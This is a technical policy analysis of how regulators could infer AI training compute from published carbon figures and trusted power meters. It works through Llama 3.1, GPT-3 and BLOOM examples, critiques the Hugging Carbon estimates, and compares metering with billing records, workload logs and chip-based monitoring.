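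Without a published factor, a regulator should establish the location before the year. Garland and Heneghan list India at 671 g/kWh and France at 41, a 16-fold difference, compared with the 2.7-fold swing within France. In Luccioni and Hernandez-Garcia's survey, Canadian grids ranged from 1.3 to 52.9 g/kWh depending on the province, so confusing two provinces could change the inferred electricity use by a factor of 40.

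## How well does the full calculation recover known training compute?

The training compute and carbon emissions of Meta's language model Llama 3.1 405B are both public. A regulator who knew the emissions, emission factor, chip, number format and utilisation could calculate the compute to within 16%. A regulator who knew only the emissions could narrow the compute only to a 260-fold range. The 16% figure makes the method look more accurate than it is, because Meta calculated the emissions from GPU-hours and did not measure the electricity.

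### From Meta's tonnes back to operations

Meta's model card for Llama 3.1, a fact sheet published with the models, covers models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. Training all three took 39.3 million H100 GPU-hours. Meta puts the location-based emissions at 11,390 tonnes and the market-based emissions at zero. The largest model accounts for 30.84 million of the GPU-hours and 8,930 tonnes of the location-based emissions. Notebookcheck, a computer hardware site, puts that model's training compute at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

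The market-based emissions figure of zero provides no information about compute. The table starts from the 8,930 tonnes and shows how the compute estimate narrows as the regulator learns more.

| What the regulator knows | Inferred training compute | Compared with 3.8 × 10^25 |
|---|---|---|
| The tonnes | 7 × 10^24 to 1.9 × 10^27 FLOP | 0.2 to 50 times |
| Also the emission factor and PUE | 1.2 × 10^25 to 9.1 × 10^25 FLOP | 0.3 to 2.4 times |
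| Also the chip and number format | 2.2 × 10^25 to 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP | 0.6 to 1.7 times |
| Also a utilisation of about 40% | 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP | 1.16 times |

The first row covers emission factors from 0.02 to 0.7 kg/kWh and chips ranging from an A100 at 20% utilisation to an H100 at the fastest 8-bit training speed Nvidia lists. The resulting compute estimates range from below the EU threshold to 19 times California's threshold.

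The card does not state an emission factor, but the GPU-hours imply one. At 700 W each, the chips would have used 21.6 GWh, so 8,930 tonnes works out to 0.414 kg/kWh. The two smaller models give 0.411 and 0.416, so Meta evidently multiplied the hours by the rated power and a constant. The card describes its power figure as the chip's peak capacity adjusted for power usage efficiency, so the constant is probably an emission factor multiplied by PUE. With a PUE of 1.1, the factor would be 0.376, close to the US average for 2020. A regulator who instead assumed the 2024 average of 0.341 would infer 4.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which is 27% too high.

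Dividing the emissions in tonnes by the carbon intensity of 0.414, and then by 700 W per GPU, just gives back Meta's own GPU-hours, so the last row of the table tests only the assumed utilisation. The reported compute implies 35% utilisation, while Meta reported about 40% during the main phase of training. Restarts or later training stages could explain the difference.

Readers of the card could not easily see any of this. On the model's discussion page, mrchrisadams quoted the totals and asked how Meta had arrived at them, in *What is the methodology used to measure the carbon footprint of training*.

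Newkirk and colleagues measured 975 W per chip on a server training a smaller Llama model. At that power and a PUE of 1.1, the building's meter would have recorded about 33 GWh for the 405B run, compared with about 24 GWh by Meta's method. A regulator who wrongly assumed that Meta's emissions figure covered the whole building would infer 3.2 × 10^25 FLOP, which is 17% too low. The estimate can therefore be too high or too low, depending on what the regulator thinks the figure covers.

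The "known" compute isn't exact either. In its speed tests, Nvidia counts 2.17 × 10^16 operations to train the 405B model on one sequence of 8,192 tokens. This is 9% more than the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token gives, probably because the rule leaves out comparing tokens with one another. By Nvidia's count, the run took about 4.1 × 10^25 FLOP, and the regulator's 4.4 × 10^25 would be only 6% too high.

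The two smaller models are a harder test. Meta reports training each on more than 15 trillion tokens, so the rule of six gives their approximate compute. The table again assumes 40% utilisation.

| Model | H100 hours | Carbon figure | Inferred compute | Compute from parameters and tokens | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.46 million | 420 t | 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP | 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP | 2.9 |
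| Llama 3.1 70B | 7.0 million | 2,040 t | 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP | 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP | 1.6 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 30.84 million | 8,930 t | 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP | 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP | 1.2 |

The errors range from 16% to almost threefold, even though the models share a company, chip and accounting method. By this calculation, the 70B model reaches the EU threshold, although its true compute was about a third below it. The 8B model's hours imply a utilisation of 14%, below the 20–60% range that Erben and colleagues give for language models. Those hours may include work besides the main training run, but the model card does not itemise them.

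Mistakes in secondary sources can add to the error. Notebookcheck attributes the hours and tonnes for all three models to the 405B model alone, which would raise the compute inferred for that model by 28%. It also estimates the electricity at just over 11 GWh. Dividing 11,390 tonnes by 11 GWh gives about 1 kg/kWh, more than a typical coal plant emits, so a regulator who did that division would notice something was wrong.

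### Why GPT-3 emitted 22 times as much as BLOOM

OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) has almost the same number of parameters as BLOOM. *Hugging Carbon* (Wang, Ming and colleagues, 2026) lists GPT-3's training emissions as 552.1 tonnes and its training compute as 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP. With 176 billion parameters and 366 billion training tokens, BLOOM took about 3.9 × 10^23 FLOP. Its lower emissions figure, which covers only the GPUs, is 24.7 tonnes. A regulator who assumed the same emissions per operation for both models would conclude that GPT-3 took 22 times as much compute as BLOOM, when it took a fifth less.

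The 552.1 tonnes come from a 2021 estimate by Patterson and colleagues, who put GPT-3's electricity at 1,287 MWh and its emission factor at 429 g/kWh. Those inputs make it possible to split the difference into its causes:

| Cause | GPT-3 | BLOOM | Effect on the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | 429 g/kWh | 57 g/kWh | × 7.5 |
| Hardware (energy per operation, all equipment) | 14.8 pJ, V100 chips | 5.2 pJ, A100 chips | × 2.8 |
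| Boundary | Whole data centre, 1,287 MWh | GPUs only, 433 of about 564 MWh | × 1.3 |
| Training compute | 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP | 3.9 × 10^23 FLOP | × 0.8 |
| Carbon figure | 552.1 t | 24.7 t | × 22 |

Most of the gap comes from the difference in grid carbon intensity, but correcting for that alone would still make GPT-3's training compute look three times as large as BLOOM's. The regulator would also need to know that OpenAI used an older chip at about 20% utilisation, and that the BLOOM figure covers only the GPUs.

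Such gaps are common. In Luccioni and Hernandez-Garcia's survey of 95 models, those trained on hydroelectric power emitted about a hundredth as much as models that used similar amounts of energy from coal or gas. But the survey can't be used to test the conversion from energy to compute, because its energy figures were also calculated by multiplying rated power by training time.

### What Hugging Carbon estimated

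Wang and colleagues applied the chain to far more models, but in the easier direction, from compute to carbon. They selected the 5,227 models with more than 5,000 downloads on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models. They estimate that training these models emitted 60,000 tonnes of CO2e, give or take 24,000.

Their method reduces everything except compute to one number, the emissions per unit of compute:

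emissions per operation = (chip power ÷ chip speed) × PUE × time overhead × emission factor

The time overhead covers restarts, communication between chips and similar delays. Few developers disclose all these inputs, so the researchers sorted the models into three tiers by how much information was available. To test the two lower tiers, they hid part of the information about well-documented models and estimated the emissions again.

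| Tier | Information available | Stated error | Median error in the test | 90% of errors were below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chip type, GPU-hours or total FLOP | 5–15% | – | – |
| 2 | FLOP, but not the chip or hours | 40–70% | 57% | 120% |
| 3 | Number of parameters at most | 90–150% | 99% | 192% |

About half of the models are in Tier 3. The exact shares of the 5,227 models in each tier are unclear because the paper's tier counts add up to 6,638, the number of entries before the researchers removed duplicates.

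The test results are weaker than the paper's summary suggests. Wang and colleagues describe 90% of Tier 2 estimates as differing from the true value by no more than about 1.2 times, but an error of 120% means an estimate can be 2.2 times the true value. A 120% error bound also sets no limit on underestimates, since no estimate can be more than 100% too low. For Tier 3, the 192% error bound allows estimates up to 2.9 times the true value.

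The paper's stated errors also don't quite match its component errors. The stated error for Tier 2 is 40–70%, but combining the paper's typical errors for compute, power, utilisation, time overhead and emission factor gives 19–42%. The 40–70% range is more believable, because half of the test estimates were off by more than 57%.

A comparison with disclosed emissions gives similar results. For 292 models whose developers published a carbon figure, the median error was 32%. After the researchers trimmed the extreme cases, the estimates were within a factor of two for 74% of models and within a factor of three for 82%. About a quarter of the estimates were therefore off by more than a factor of two, even though the researchers had far more information about compute than a regulator would have.

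Some of the disclosed figures were wrong. Of the 338 models with a published figure, Wang and colleagues excluded 46 as unreliable or implausible. One was Cosmos-Reason1, a 7-billion-parameter Nvidia model with listed emissions of 5,380 tonnes and training compute of 3.26 × 10^21 FLOP. That is almost ten times GPT-3's emissions for about a hundredth of its compute, and the emissions figure no longer appears on the model's page. Another model's listed emissions were 0.04 grams, equivalent to running an A100 for about a second. A regulator needs to check that disclosed figures are plausible before converting them to compute.

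Developers also rarely publish the inputs that would make the conversion reliable. Of the 5,227 models, 15 had a published electricity figure and five had a published emission factor, so dividing a carbon figure by the developer's own factor would have worked for at most five.

### Running the regression backwards

Wang and colleagues fitted a statistical relationship between emissions, compute, emission factor and type of chip:

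ln(tonnes) = −39.25 + 0.83 ln(FLOP) + 0.85 ln(emission factor) + chip term

The chip term is zero for A100-class chips, −0.83 for H100-class chips and +0.63 for all others. The H100 term corresponds to 56% lower emissions than on A100-class chips. The 0.83 before compute is an elasticity, so emissions rise by about 0.83% when compute rises by 1%, and by a factor of 6.8 when compute rises tenfold. Similarly, the 0.85 means that emissions rise by about 0.85% when the emission factor rises by 1%.

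The compute elasticity has a standard error of only 0.034, so the data clearly support a value below one. The emission-factor elasticity is much less precise, with a standard error of 0.36, so its true value could plausibly be anywhere between about 0.1 and 1.6. The saving on H100-class chips could be anywhere between 16% and 77%.

Emissions may rise more slowly than compute because developers run large jobs more efficiently than small ones. Meta's three Llama 3.1 models fit that pattern. From smallest to largest, they emitted 0.58, 0.32 and 0.24 tonnes per 10^21 FLOP, which gives an elasticity of 0.77. If a regulator calculated a fixed rate from the 8B model and applied it to the 405B model's emissions, they would infer 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, 40% of the true figure. Random errors in the FLOP estimates could also have lowered the elasticity by flattening the fitted line.

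The next table uses the paper's results to estimate training compute for the three large models discussed above. The first method divides each model's emissions by the paper's average for language models, 0.13 tonnes per 10^21 FLOP. The second solves the regression for compute, given the emission factor and the class of chip. The third uses the chip's power and peak speed, and assumes 40% utilisation. The ratio of each estimate to the known compute is in brackets.

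| Model | Known compute | One average | Regression | Chip and factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3.1 × 10^23 | 4.2 × 10^24 (14) | 8.3 × 10^23 (2.6) | 7.0 × 10^23 (2.2) |
| BLOOM | 3.9 × 10^23 | 1.9 × 10^23 (0.5) | 3.3 × 10^23 (0.8) | 4.9 × 10^23 (1.3) |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 6.9 × 10^25 (1.8) | 1.6 × 10^26 (4.1) | 4.4 × 10^25 (1.2) |

The regression estimates BLOOM's training compute well but puts Llama above California's threshold, when its actual compute was far below it. Wang and colleagues did not design the regression for this purpose, and one fitted to predict compute from carbon would do somewhat better. A regulator who knows the chip has little reason to use either, because the ordinary hardware calculation is more accurate for Llama and GPT-3 and about as good for BLOOM.

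### How much of the fit is circular?

Emissions and compute are related partly because Wang and colleagues calculated some of the emissions from compute. When a Tier 1 model has a known FLOP total but no training hours, they estimate the hours by dividing the FLOP by the chip's peak speed, an assumed utilisation and the number of chips. They then multiply the hours by power and an emission factor. The resulting emissions are proportional to FLOP by construction, so we can't learn anything about real training runs by plotting one against the other.

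The paper doesn't report how many points in the regression have emissions calculated from FLOP, but its disclosure counts set a minimum. Tier 1 contains 606 models by one of its counts. Across the whole dataset, developers disclosed emissions for 292 models, training hours for 179 and electricity for 15. Even with no overlap, these groups cover only 486 models, so at least 120 of the 606, or about a fifth, must have emissions calculated from FLOP. The true number is probably higher, because developers such as Meta disclose both training hours and emissions.

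Wang and colleagues estimate that training Llama 3.1 405B emitted 8,176 tonnes of CO2e, close to Meta's figure of 8,930, and present the comparison as support for their method. Under their assumptions for H100s, eight-chip servers and a US life-cycle factor of 0.384 kg/kWh, Meta's GPU-hours would give about 10,900 tonnes, while a training compute of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP would give about 8,300. The published estimate is much closer to the second figure, which suggests that they calculated it from compute rather than GPU-hours.

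The saving on H100-class chips is also partly an assumption. For points calculated from FLOP, the paper's table of power, speed and utilisation implies that an H100 uses 63% less energy per operation than an A100. A fitted saving of 56% is therefore weak evidence about real clusters. The emission factor has the same problem. Only 54 of the 5,227 models came with a training region, so the researchers inferred other locations from the developer's affiliation or used a world average of 0.445 kg/kWh, then multiplied by the resulting factor to calculate emissions.

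The fit is only partly circular. If every point were derived from FLOP, the elasticity would be exactly one, but it is 0.83. The models with disclosed hours or emissions must be pulling it down, and their data reflect how long training actually took. But their emissions are usually calculated from GPU-hours too, so they mainly test utilisation, as with Llama.

Wang and colleagues attribute 66% of the uncertainty in emissions to compute, 27% to hardware and 7% to the emission factor. These shares follow almost entirely from their assumed errors of 30%, 20% and 10%, whose squares are in the ratio 64:29:7. The shares therefore don't show that the emission factor matters little, because its error is far larger than 10% for a regulator who has to guess it.

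For mixture-of-experts models, the researchers also apply a correction factor of 1.5 for the extra work of routing data between parts of the model, and they appear to include it in the FLOP estimate. Much of that overhead is time spent waiting and communicating, which the legal definition doesn't count, so their compute estimate for these models could be 50% higher than the legal total.

The unit also needs correcting. The paper gives average emissions of 0.14 tonnes per "EFLOP" for foundation and standalone models and 0.23 for fine-tuned ones. An exaFLOP is normally 10^18 operations, but by that definition GPT-3 would have emitted 44,000 tonnes, 80 times the accepted estimate, and each operation would have used about 300 times as much energy as on an A100.

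The figures make sense only if the unit is 10^21 FLOP. For a run of 10^24 FLOP at the world-average emission factor, the paper's regression gives 356 tonnes on A100-class chips and 156 on H100-class chips, or 0.36 and 0.16 tonnes per 10^21 FLOP. A regulator who used the printed unit would divide Llama's 8,930 tonnes by 0.14 and infer 6 × 10^22 FLOP, which is too low by a factor of about 600.

### The errors combined

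The next table brings together the errors from every link in the calculation for two hypothetical models. The developer of the well-documented model publishes its emission factor, itemises embodied emissions and training activities, and tells the regulator the chip type, number format and utilisation. For the poorly documented model, the regulator has only an emissions figure in tonnes.

An entry of 1.2 means the estimate could be 1.2 times too high or too low. Where the regulator has to guess a value, the entry is based on a guess in the middle of the plausible range on a logarithmic scale, so a 35-fold range of emission factors gives an error of up to a factor of 5.9 in either direction.

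| Link | Well documented | Poorly documented | Basis for the poorly documented case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emission factor, including area, year and method | 1.02 | 5.9 | 0.02 to 0.7 kg/kWh |
| Embodied emissions | 1.0 | 1.14 | None, or the 23% median share |
| Equipment covered, including PUE | 1.05 | 1.5 | Chips only, or a whole building at 2.3 times their power |
| Activities covered | 1.1 | 1.2 | Final run only, or development adding half |
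| Energy per operation | 1.2 | 4.0 | 16-fold range across chips, formats and utilisation |
| All links, independent errors | 1.24 | 10 | |
| All links, errors in the same direction | 1.4 | 48 | |

If the documentation is good and the errors are independent, the estimate falls just within the Commission's 30% margin. If the errors all have the same sign, it falls outside that margin but within the twofold gap between the two standard methods. A regulator could use such an estimate to question a declaration, but not to reject one that was only slightly too low.

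Without documentation, an error of a factor of ten is normal. Erben and colleagues would treat a gap that large as evidence of non-compliance, but this test would flag many honest developers. An estimate would have to reach 10^26 FLOP, California's threshold, before the regulator could be reasonably confident that a model was above the EU's threshold of 10^25, and it would have to fall to 10^24 before the regulator could be reasonably confident that the model was below it.

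Estimates can be worse than in the poorly documented case, which leaves out market-based figures (which can be zero), company-wide totals and unit errors. Any of these can make the estimate meaningless. The case also assumes that the tonnes were calculated from measured electricity rather than from the developer's own GPU-hours.

In the well-documented case, the estimate depends heavily on the utilisation figure. Assuming 40% utilisation made the estimate for Llama 3.1 8B almost three times too high, even though the chip and the hours were public. The 1.2 in the table applies only when the regulator knows the utilisation of that run.

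### Anthropic's disclosure

Outside estimates of training compute can also be wrong when they don't involve energy. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with less than 10^26 FLOP, including some that advanced the state of the art. Kaplan added that public estimates of their compute had typically been too high.

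Those estimates did not necessarily use electricity or carbon. Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*, which presents a widely used dataset, lists hardware details and usage as a main basis for estimating unreported compute. In a comment on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong thread, Vladimir Nesov explained that a guess of 3 × 10^26 operations for one generation of Anthropic's Opus models rested on Anthropic's prices, its probable profit and a training cluster equivalent to about 50,000 H100s. After the disclosure, Nesov halved the assumed cluster size and supposed that Anthropic had trained in 16-bit rather than 8-bit numbers.

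The disclosure shows that informed outsiders can misjudge assumptions that an energy-based estimate also needs, including the number format and utilisation, but it doesn't show that energy-based estimates run high. Nobody can use it to test the full calculation either, because Anthropic gave an upper limit for most models instead of a total for each, and published no electricity figures with it.

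The choice of threshold may matter more to regulators than the errors in past estimates. If leading models now use less than 10^26 FLOP, many could fall between the EU's threshold and California's, which differ by a factor of ten, the same as the typical error on a poorly documented carbon figure. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish warned that a threshold of 10^26 on its own could miss capable models. Since June the company has recommended lowering it to 10^25 for large developers, and McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors.

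## Can metered power do what reported figures cannot?

A regulator that controls the meter can measure electricity use without relying on the developer's honesty or an emission factor, but it still has to convert electricity into operations. If nothing else is known about a training run, a trusted meter reduces the typical error in the compute estimate from a factor of ten to a factor of four.

### What a trusted meter changes

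Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, describe a trustworthy meter as one that an outside verifier specifies, installs and owns, and that would show any tampering. The meter can clamp onto the cable that supplies a rack of servers or a whole building, so existing data centres could add one. Its readings don't pass through any chip or software that the operator controls.

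The meter itself adds almost no error. According to *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026), the billing meters between regional grids can be accurate to 0.1%, and other common types to 0.2% or 0.5%.

The next table compares an undocumented carbon figure, the worst case so far, with a trusted meter on the computers' own electricity supply. As before, an entry of 1.2 means the estimate could be 1.2 times too high or too low.

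| Link | Carbon figure only | Trusted meter only |
|---|---|---|
| Emission factor | 5.9 | 1.0 |
| Embodied emissions | 1.14 | 1.0 |
| Equipment covered | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Activities covered | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Energy per operation | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| All links, independent errors | 10 | 4.0 |
| All links, errors in the same direction | 48 | 4.8 |

For a well-documented run, metering hardly changes the accuracy of the compute estimate, because the developer has already published its emission factor and itemised its electricity use. A meter reading would still have given independent evidence about Llama 3.1, whereas the reported emissions added no new evidence because Meta calculated them from its own GPU-hours.

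A regulator might use power readings to find out whether a large cluster exists, whether it is training a model, and how many operations it has performed. Answering these questions requires different meters in different places, and the readings are least useful for counting operations.

### Does a large cluster exist?

A cluster of 10,000 H100s draws about 10 MW and, at 40% utilisation, reaches the EU threshold in about a month. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) concludes that clusters of this size are still mostly detectable, mainly by satellite, because their cooling equipment is unusual for such a small building. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that this detection limit rests on a single analysis of public data.

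The size of an electrical load doesn't identify an AI cluster. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide draw more than 10 MW, and smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines can have equally large and steady loads. The regulator also needs the utilities' cooperation to see the load at all.

Parshall looked in US grid data for much smaller clusters, down to 16 H100s, the largest that one draft treaty would leave unregistered. With its servers and cooling, a 16-H100 cluster draws about 26 kW, as much as 20 average households, which practically rules out running it on a residential meter.

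The cluster would also look odd among businesses, because it runs day and night. Parshall measures this with the load factor:

load factor = average load ÷ peak load

A typical business has a load factor of about 0.5, while a cluster that runs constantly has a load factor close to 1. In a sample of 796 buildings averaging more than 50 kW, only six had a typical monthly load factor above 0.9. About 943,000 US commercial buildings average more than 25 kW. If the same share of them had a load this flat, inspectors would have about 7,000 buildings to visit. But the sample is not representative, and using the share from a national model of the building stock would leave fewer than 20.

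Utilities can also look for electricity that no customer's meter accounts for. The customer readings along a power line should add up to the reading at the head of the line, apart from small losses, so a larger gap points to unmetered use. Parshall reports that the Canadian utility BC Hydro used such comparisons against cannabis growers who were stealing power, and cut the theft by more than 80%. Each site drew an estimated 20–40 kW, about the same as a 16-chip cluster.

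Load data can't settle every case, so Parshall also estimates how many random inspections a year would give a 95% chance of finding an undeclared training run within two years. Finding a run of 10^26 FLOP (California's threshold) on 16-chip clusters would take fewer than 3,000. Finding one of 10^25 FLOP (the EU's threshold) would take 21,000 to 24,000, because a smaller run leaves less to find, or about 40,000 on less favourable assumptions. The US workplace safety agency carries out about 30,000 inspections a year, so checking for runs at California's threshold looks manageable, but checking at the EU's might not be.

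These results apply to a country that can trust its own grid data. Parshall also leaves out power generated off the grid, which is a growing gap. Better Data Center Project's *How AI is powered* (2026) counts 177 GW of planned gas capacity dedicated to data centres. A meter on the computers would record that electricity, but a regulator can install one only at a site it already knows about.

Searching customers' electricity records is also intrusive. Sacramento's municipal utility gave police lists of customers whose average load exceeded 3.8 kW, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, has sued over it. Erben and colleagues list energy tracking as one way to find undeclared clusters, but suggest that monitoring without the owner's agreement may be best as a last resort, for high-risk companies suspected of persistent fraud.

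### Is the cluster training a model?

Training causes regular swings in power draw. In the usual method, all the chips calculate at the same time, then exchange their results before starting the next step. Power drops by about 30% during the exchange and rises again when the chips resume calculating. The cycle repeats about once a second. Chips that answer customers' requests don't share this pattern, because requests arrive and finish at different times.

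Kimpson, Baker and Graham built a detector that looks for this rhythm in the power draw of a whole data centre. It takes five minutes of readings, divides them into overlapping 16-second pieces and measures how strong each frequency is in each piece. It then searches for a strong frequency that persists from one piece to the next, allowing it to drift slowly. Real training speeds up and slows down as chips overheat or network links become congested, so this allowance matters:

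| Drift in the training rhythm | Runs found by the new detector | Runs found by a search for one fixed frequency |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 98% |
| 0.1 cycles per second | 100% | 59% |
| 0.4 cycles per second | 100% | 23% |

Even with the largest drift tested, the detector found 96% of undisguised training runs. Its threshold was set so that 1% of five-minute recordings without a large training run caused a false alarm.

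The meter has to take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. With one reading a second, detection fell to 33%. The smart meters used for billing at most US commercial premises are far too slow, since they record use every 15 minutes or every hour. The regulator would need to install a dedicated meter, although not an expensive laboratory instrument.

At a 1% false-alarm rate per five-minute period, a data centre with no large training run would trigger about three false alarms a day, because a day contains 288 such periods. Kimpson, Baker and Graham therefore also tested a rule that accumulates evidence from successive periods. In 2,000 simulated days without a large training run, that rule produced three false alarms.

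The detector finds a regular schedule, which can have causes other than training. Running a large batch of evaluations can produce a similar rhythm, and so can the power controls built into a chip. A data centre may also have permission to fine-tune models or train small ones, and that work would trigger the detector too, so the regulator would have to investigate before accusing anyone.

All of these results come from simulated power data. The simulation of training uses published measurements, but the researchers designed the simulation of customers' requests themselves and have not compared it with real recordings. Measurements from whole data centres are proprietary, so an outside group could not easily have done better.

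*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) instead checks the current supplied to a GPU against a reference for the declared work. This requires a reference the regulator can trust and a sensor much closer to the chips than a building's meter.

### How many operations did it run?

Total electricity sets a limit on how many operations a cluster can have performed:

maximum compute = electricity in J ÷ lowest plausible energy per operation in J

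The regulator has to use the lowest energy per operation because a higher value might leave out operations that the chips did perform. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson and colleagues measured the energy per operation on an A100 doing matrix multiplication and found between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules with 16-bit numbers, and between 0.79 and 19.5 picojoules across all the formats they tried. The table applies the lowest values to A100s whose own supply meter recorded 5 GWh, on the assumption that the chips used all of it.

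| Assumption | Energy per operation | Training compute from 5 GWh |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary 16-bit training at 40% utilisation | 3.2 pJ | 5.6 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Upper bound, 16-bit numbers confirmed | 1.10 pJ | 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Upper bound, any format | 0.79 pJ | 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP |

The upper bounds are about three and four times the compute of an ordinary run because matrix multiplication keeps the chip almost constantly busy, while real training uses a lot of electricity on waiting and moving data. No ordinary run gets close to either bound, but the regulator can't assume that a run was less efficient without evidence.

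The bound is therefore more useful for showing that a developer stayed below the threshold than for showing that one reached it. If the A100s at a site used less than 2.2 GWh in total, they can't have reached the EU threshold in any format tested. An ordinary run at that threshold would use 8.9 GWh. If a reading falls between those two figures, the regulator can't tell from the meter alone which side of the threshold the run was on. Kimpson and colleagues (2026) found that power readings alone bound undeclared computation only weakly when the operator is uncooperative.

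Detecting the training rhythm could help with the count. If each cycle is one training step, the number of cycles gives the number of steps, and the parameter formula gives the compute:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens per step × number of steps

The developer would still supply the parameters and the tokens per step, but the number of steps would come from the regulator's own meter. Kimpson, Baker and Graham did not test this use, and they designed their detector to find a repeating pattern rather than count every cycle.

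### Other ways to check training compute

Regulators have four main alternatives to metering power. They can ask cloud companies for billing records, count operations from the model's architecture and data, audit the developer's own workload logs, or use monitoring built into the chips.

| Source | Independence from the developer | Accuracy | Intrusiveness | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted power meter | High | Factor of about 4 alone, about 1.2 with full documentation | Low for building totals, higher near the chips | Energy totals now; training detection needs field tests |
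| Cloud billing records | High if the cloud company is a separate business | Good for chip-hours, factor of 3 for compute if utilisation is unknown | Moderate, reveals customers' activity | Data exist, legal access is difficult |
| Architecture-based count | Low unless an auditor checks the inputs | Often better than a hardware estimate | High if an auditor inspects the model and data | Ready |
| Workload logs | Low without an audit | About 6% error in GPU-hours, as proposed | High, covers all of a company's work | First steps under way |
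| Monitoring in chips | Potentially high | Potentially high | High | Not ready |

Cloud companies already record what each customer rents for billing. A customer that rents tens of thousands of chips joined by a fast network is probably training a large model. A regulator can put the rented hours into the hardware formula, but Erben and colleagues point out that the result is only an upper bound on a single run. Getting the records is harder because around 75% of data centres are outside Europe, so Erben and colleagues suggest a voluntary scheme in which developers ask their cloud companies for records to prove compliance. The records are less independent when the developer and the cloud company belong to the same group.

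Electricity data would show how many of the rented hours the chips spent working. Suppose a developer rents H100s for 10 million chip-hours. If the chips worked the whole time at 50% utilisation, they would perform 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP. An eight-chip server draws about 7.8 kW when busy and 1.8 kW when idle. In this example, a meter shows that the servers averaged 4.8 kW. If they were always either fully busy or idle, they were busy half the time, so the estimate falls to 8.9 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the EU threshold.

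Epoch AI prefers the architecture-based count (six times the parameters times the training tokens) when enough information is available, because hardware-based estimates usually require more assumptions. The weakness of this count is that the developer normally supplies both inputs. Anyone can count an open model's parameters, but the number of training tokens still comes from the developer.

A meter can show whether a developer's declared compute is plausible because, unlike the reported electricity figures, its reading is not calculated from that compute. If a developer declares 5 × 10^24 FLOP and its H100s used 10 GWh, each declared operation took 7.2 picojoules, four times what one would expect at 40% utilisation. Either an inefficient mixture-of-experts model or an incomplete declaration could explain the difference, but the regulator would know which developer to question.

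Workload logs could be more precise. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that AI companies record each job's GPU-hours, owner and chip type, and when it ran. Each company would classify its jobs and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would check them. Dean and Larsen think the basic version would not withstand strong pressure to cheat, but argue that extra measures could limit the error to about 6%.

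That 6% figure is for a company's total compute use. OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025 was 1.9 gigawatts, which would use about 16,600 GWh a year if it ran constantly. An error of 6% would be about 1,000 GWh, enough for a training run of 10^27 FLOP at 10 GWh per 10^25 FLOP. The logs would therefore have to be accurate for the individual model as well as in total.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports how the company divides its compute between activities. The company also plans to host independent evaluators from several organisations, with access to internal systems and data comparable to that of its own risk teams. With meter readings, these evaluators could check the logs against a site's total electricity use. If the logged jobs and idle time explained only 90% of that total, the evaluators would know that the records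 were incomplete or that the assumed power per chip was wrong.

Chips that securely recorded their own activity might come closest to counting operations directly. Erben and colleagues think such a system could be very effective, but the technology did not exist when they wrote in 2025. Introducing it would take a worldwide effort by governments, chip makers, cloud companies and developers.

Progress since then has mostly been on easier problems. According to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), Nvidia plans to verify where specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States keep their chips. Its tracking tool covers 100,000 GPUs, but Nvidia has given no start date, and the location is accurate to about 20 miles at best. A chip's location also doesn't show how many operations it has performed. An external power meter could one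 day help test chip logs, since a chip logged as mostly idle for a month should not have drawn full power throughout.

Assessments differ on how soon regulators could verify compute. The United Nations brief *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), from the organisation's scientific advisers, lists the amount and allocation of compute among the things that can be verified "today or in the near future". David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, concludes in the overview *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* that the technical tools are not ready to deploy. The assessments differ largely because the UN brief includes audits by people, which can start as soon as a company grants access, while secure hardware needs years of development.

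### How much should regulators rely on power meters?

Kimpson, Baker and Graham call power metering "a promising part of compute verification", mainly because it doesn't require trust in the operator. This is an advantage over logs and declarations, which a dishonest company could falsify. A meter also works with any make of chip, and the regulator can install one without waiting for a new generation of hardware. Parshall also sees a use for metering at declared data centres, where comparing the grid's figures with readings inside the building could limit how much undeclared computing took place.

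The case against relying on meters alone is stronger, because a meter can't show which number format a computation uses or whether it is training that legally counts or an experiment that the EU exempts. Koopmanschap and Barten combine power measurements with inspectors, cameras, network monitoring, secure chips and repeat runs of declared work.

Better readings can also reveal more than the regulator needs. Kimpson and colleagues cite earlier research in which observers recovered details of a model's architecture from a GPU's magnetic emissions. Developers would have reason to object to very fast sensors beside their chips, even if they accepted a meter at the building's entrance. A regulator could reduce that risk by storing only energy totals and the result of the training test.

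Regulators could start collecting trusted energy totals at declared sites now, since accurate meters are already in everyday use. They should wait for field tests before treating a rhythm detected in the power draw as evidence of training. Kimpson, Baker and Graham plan to measure real training on many GPUs with an external meter, but they don't yet have the hardware.
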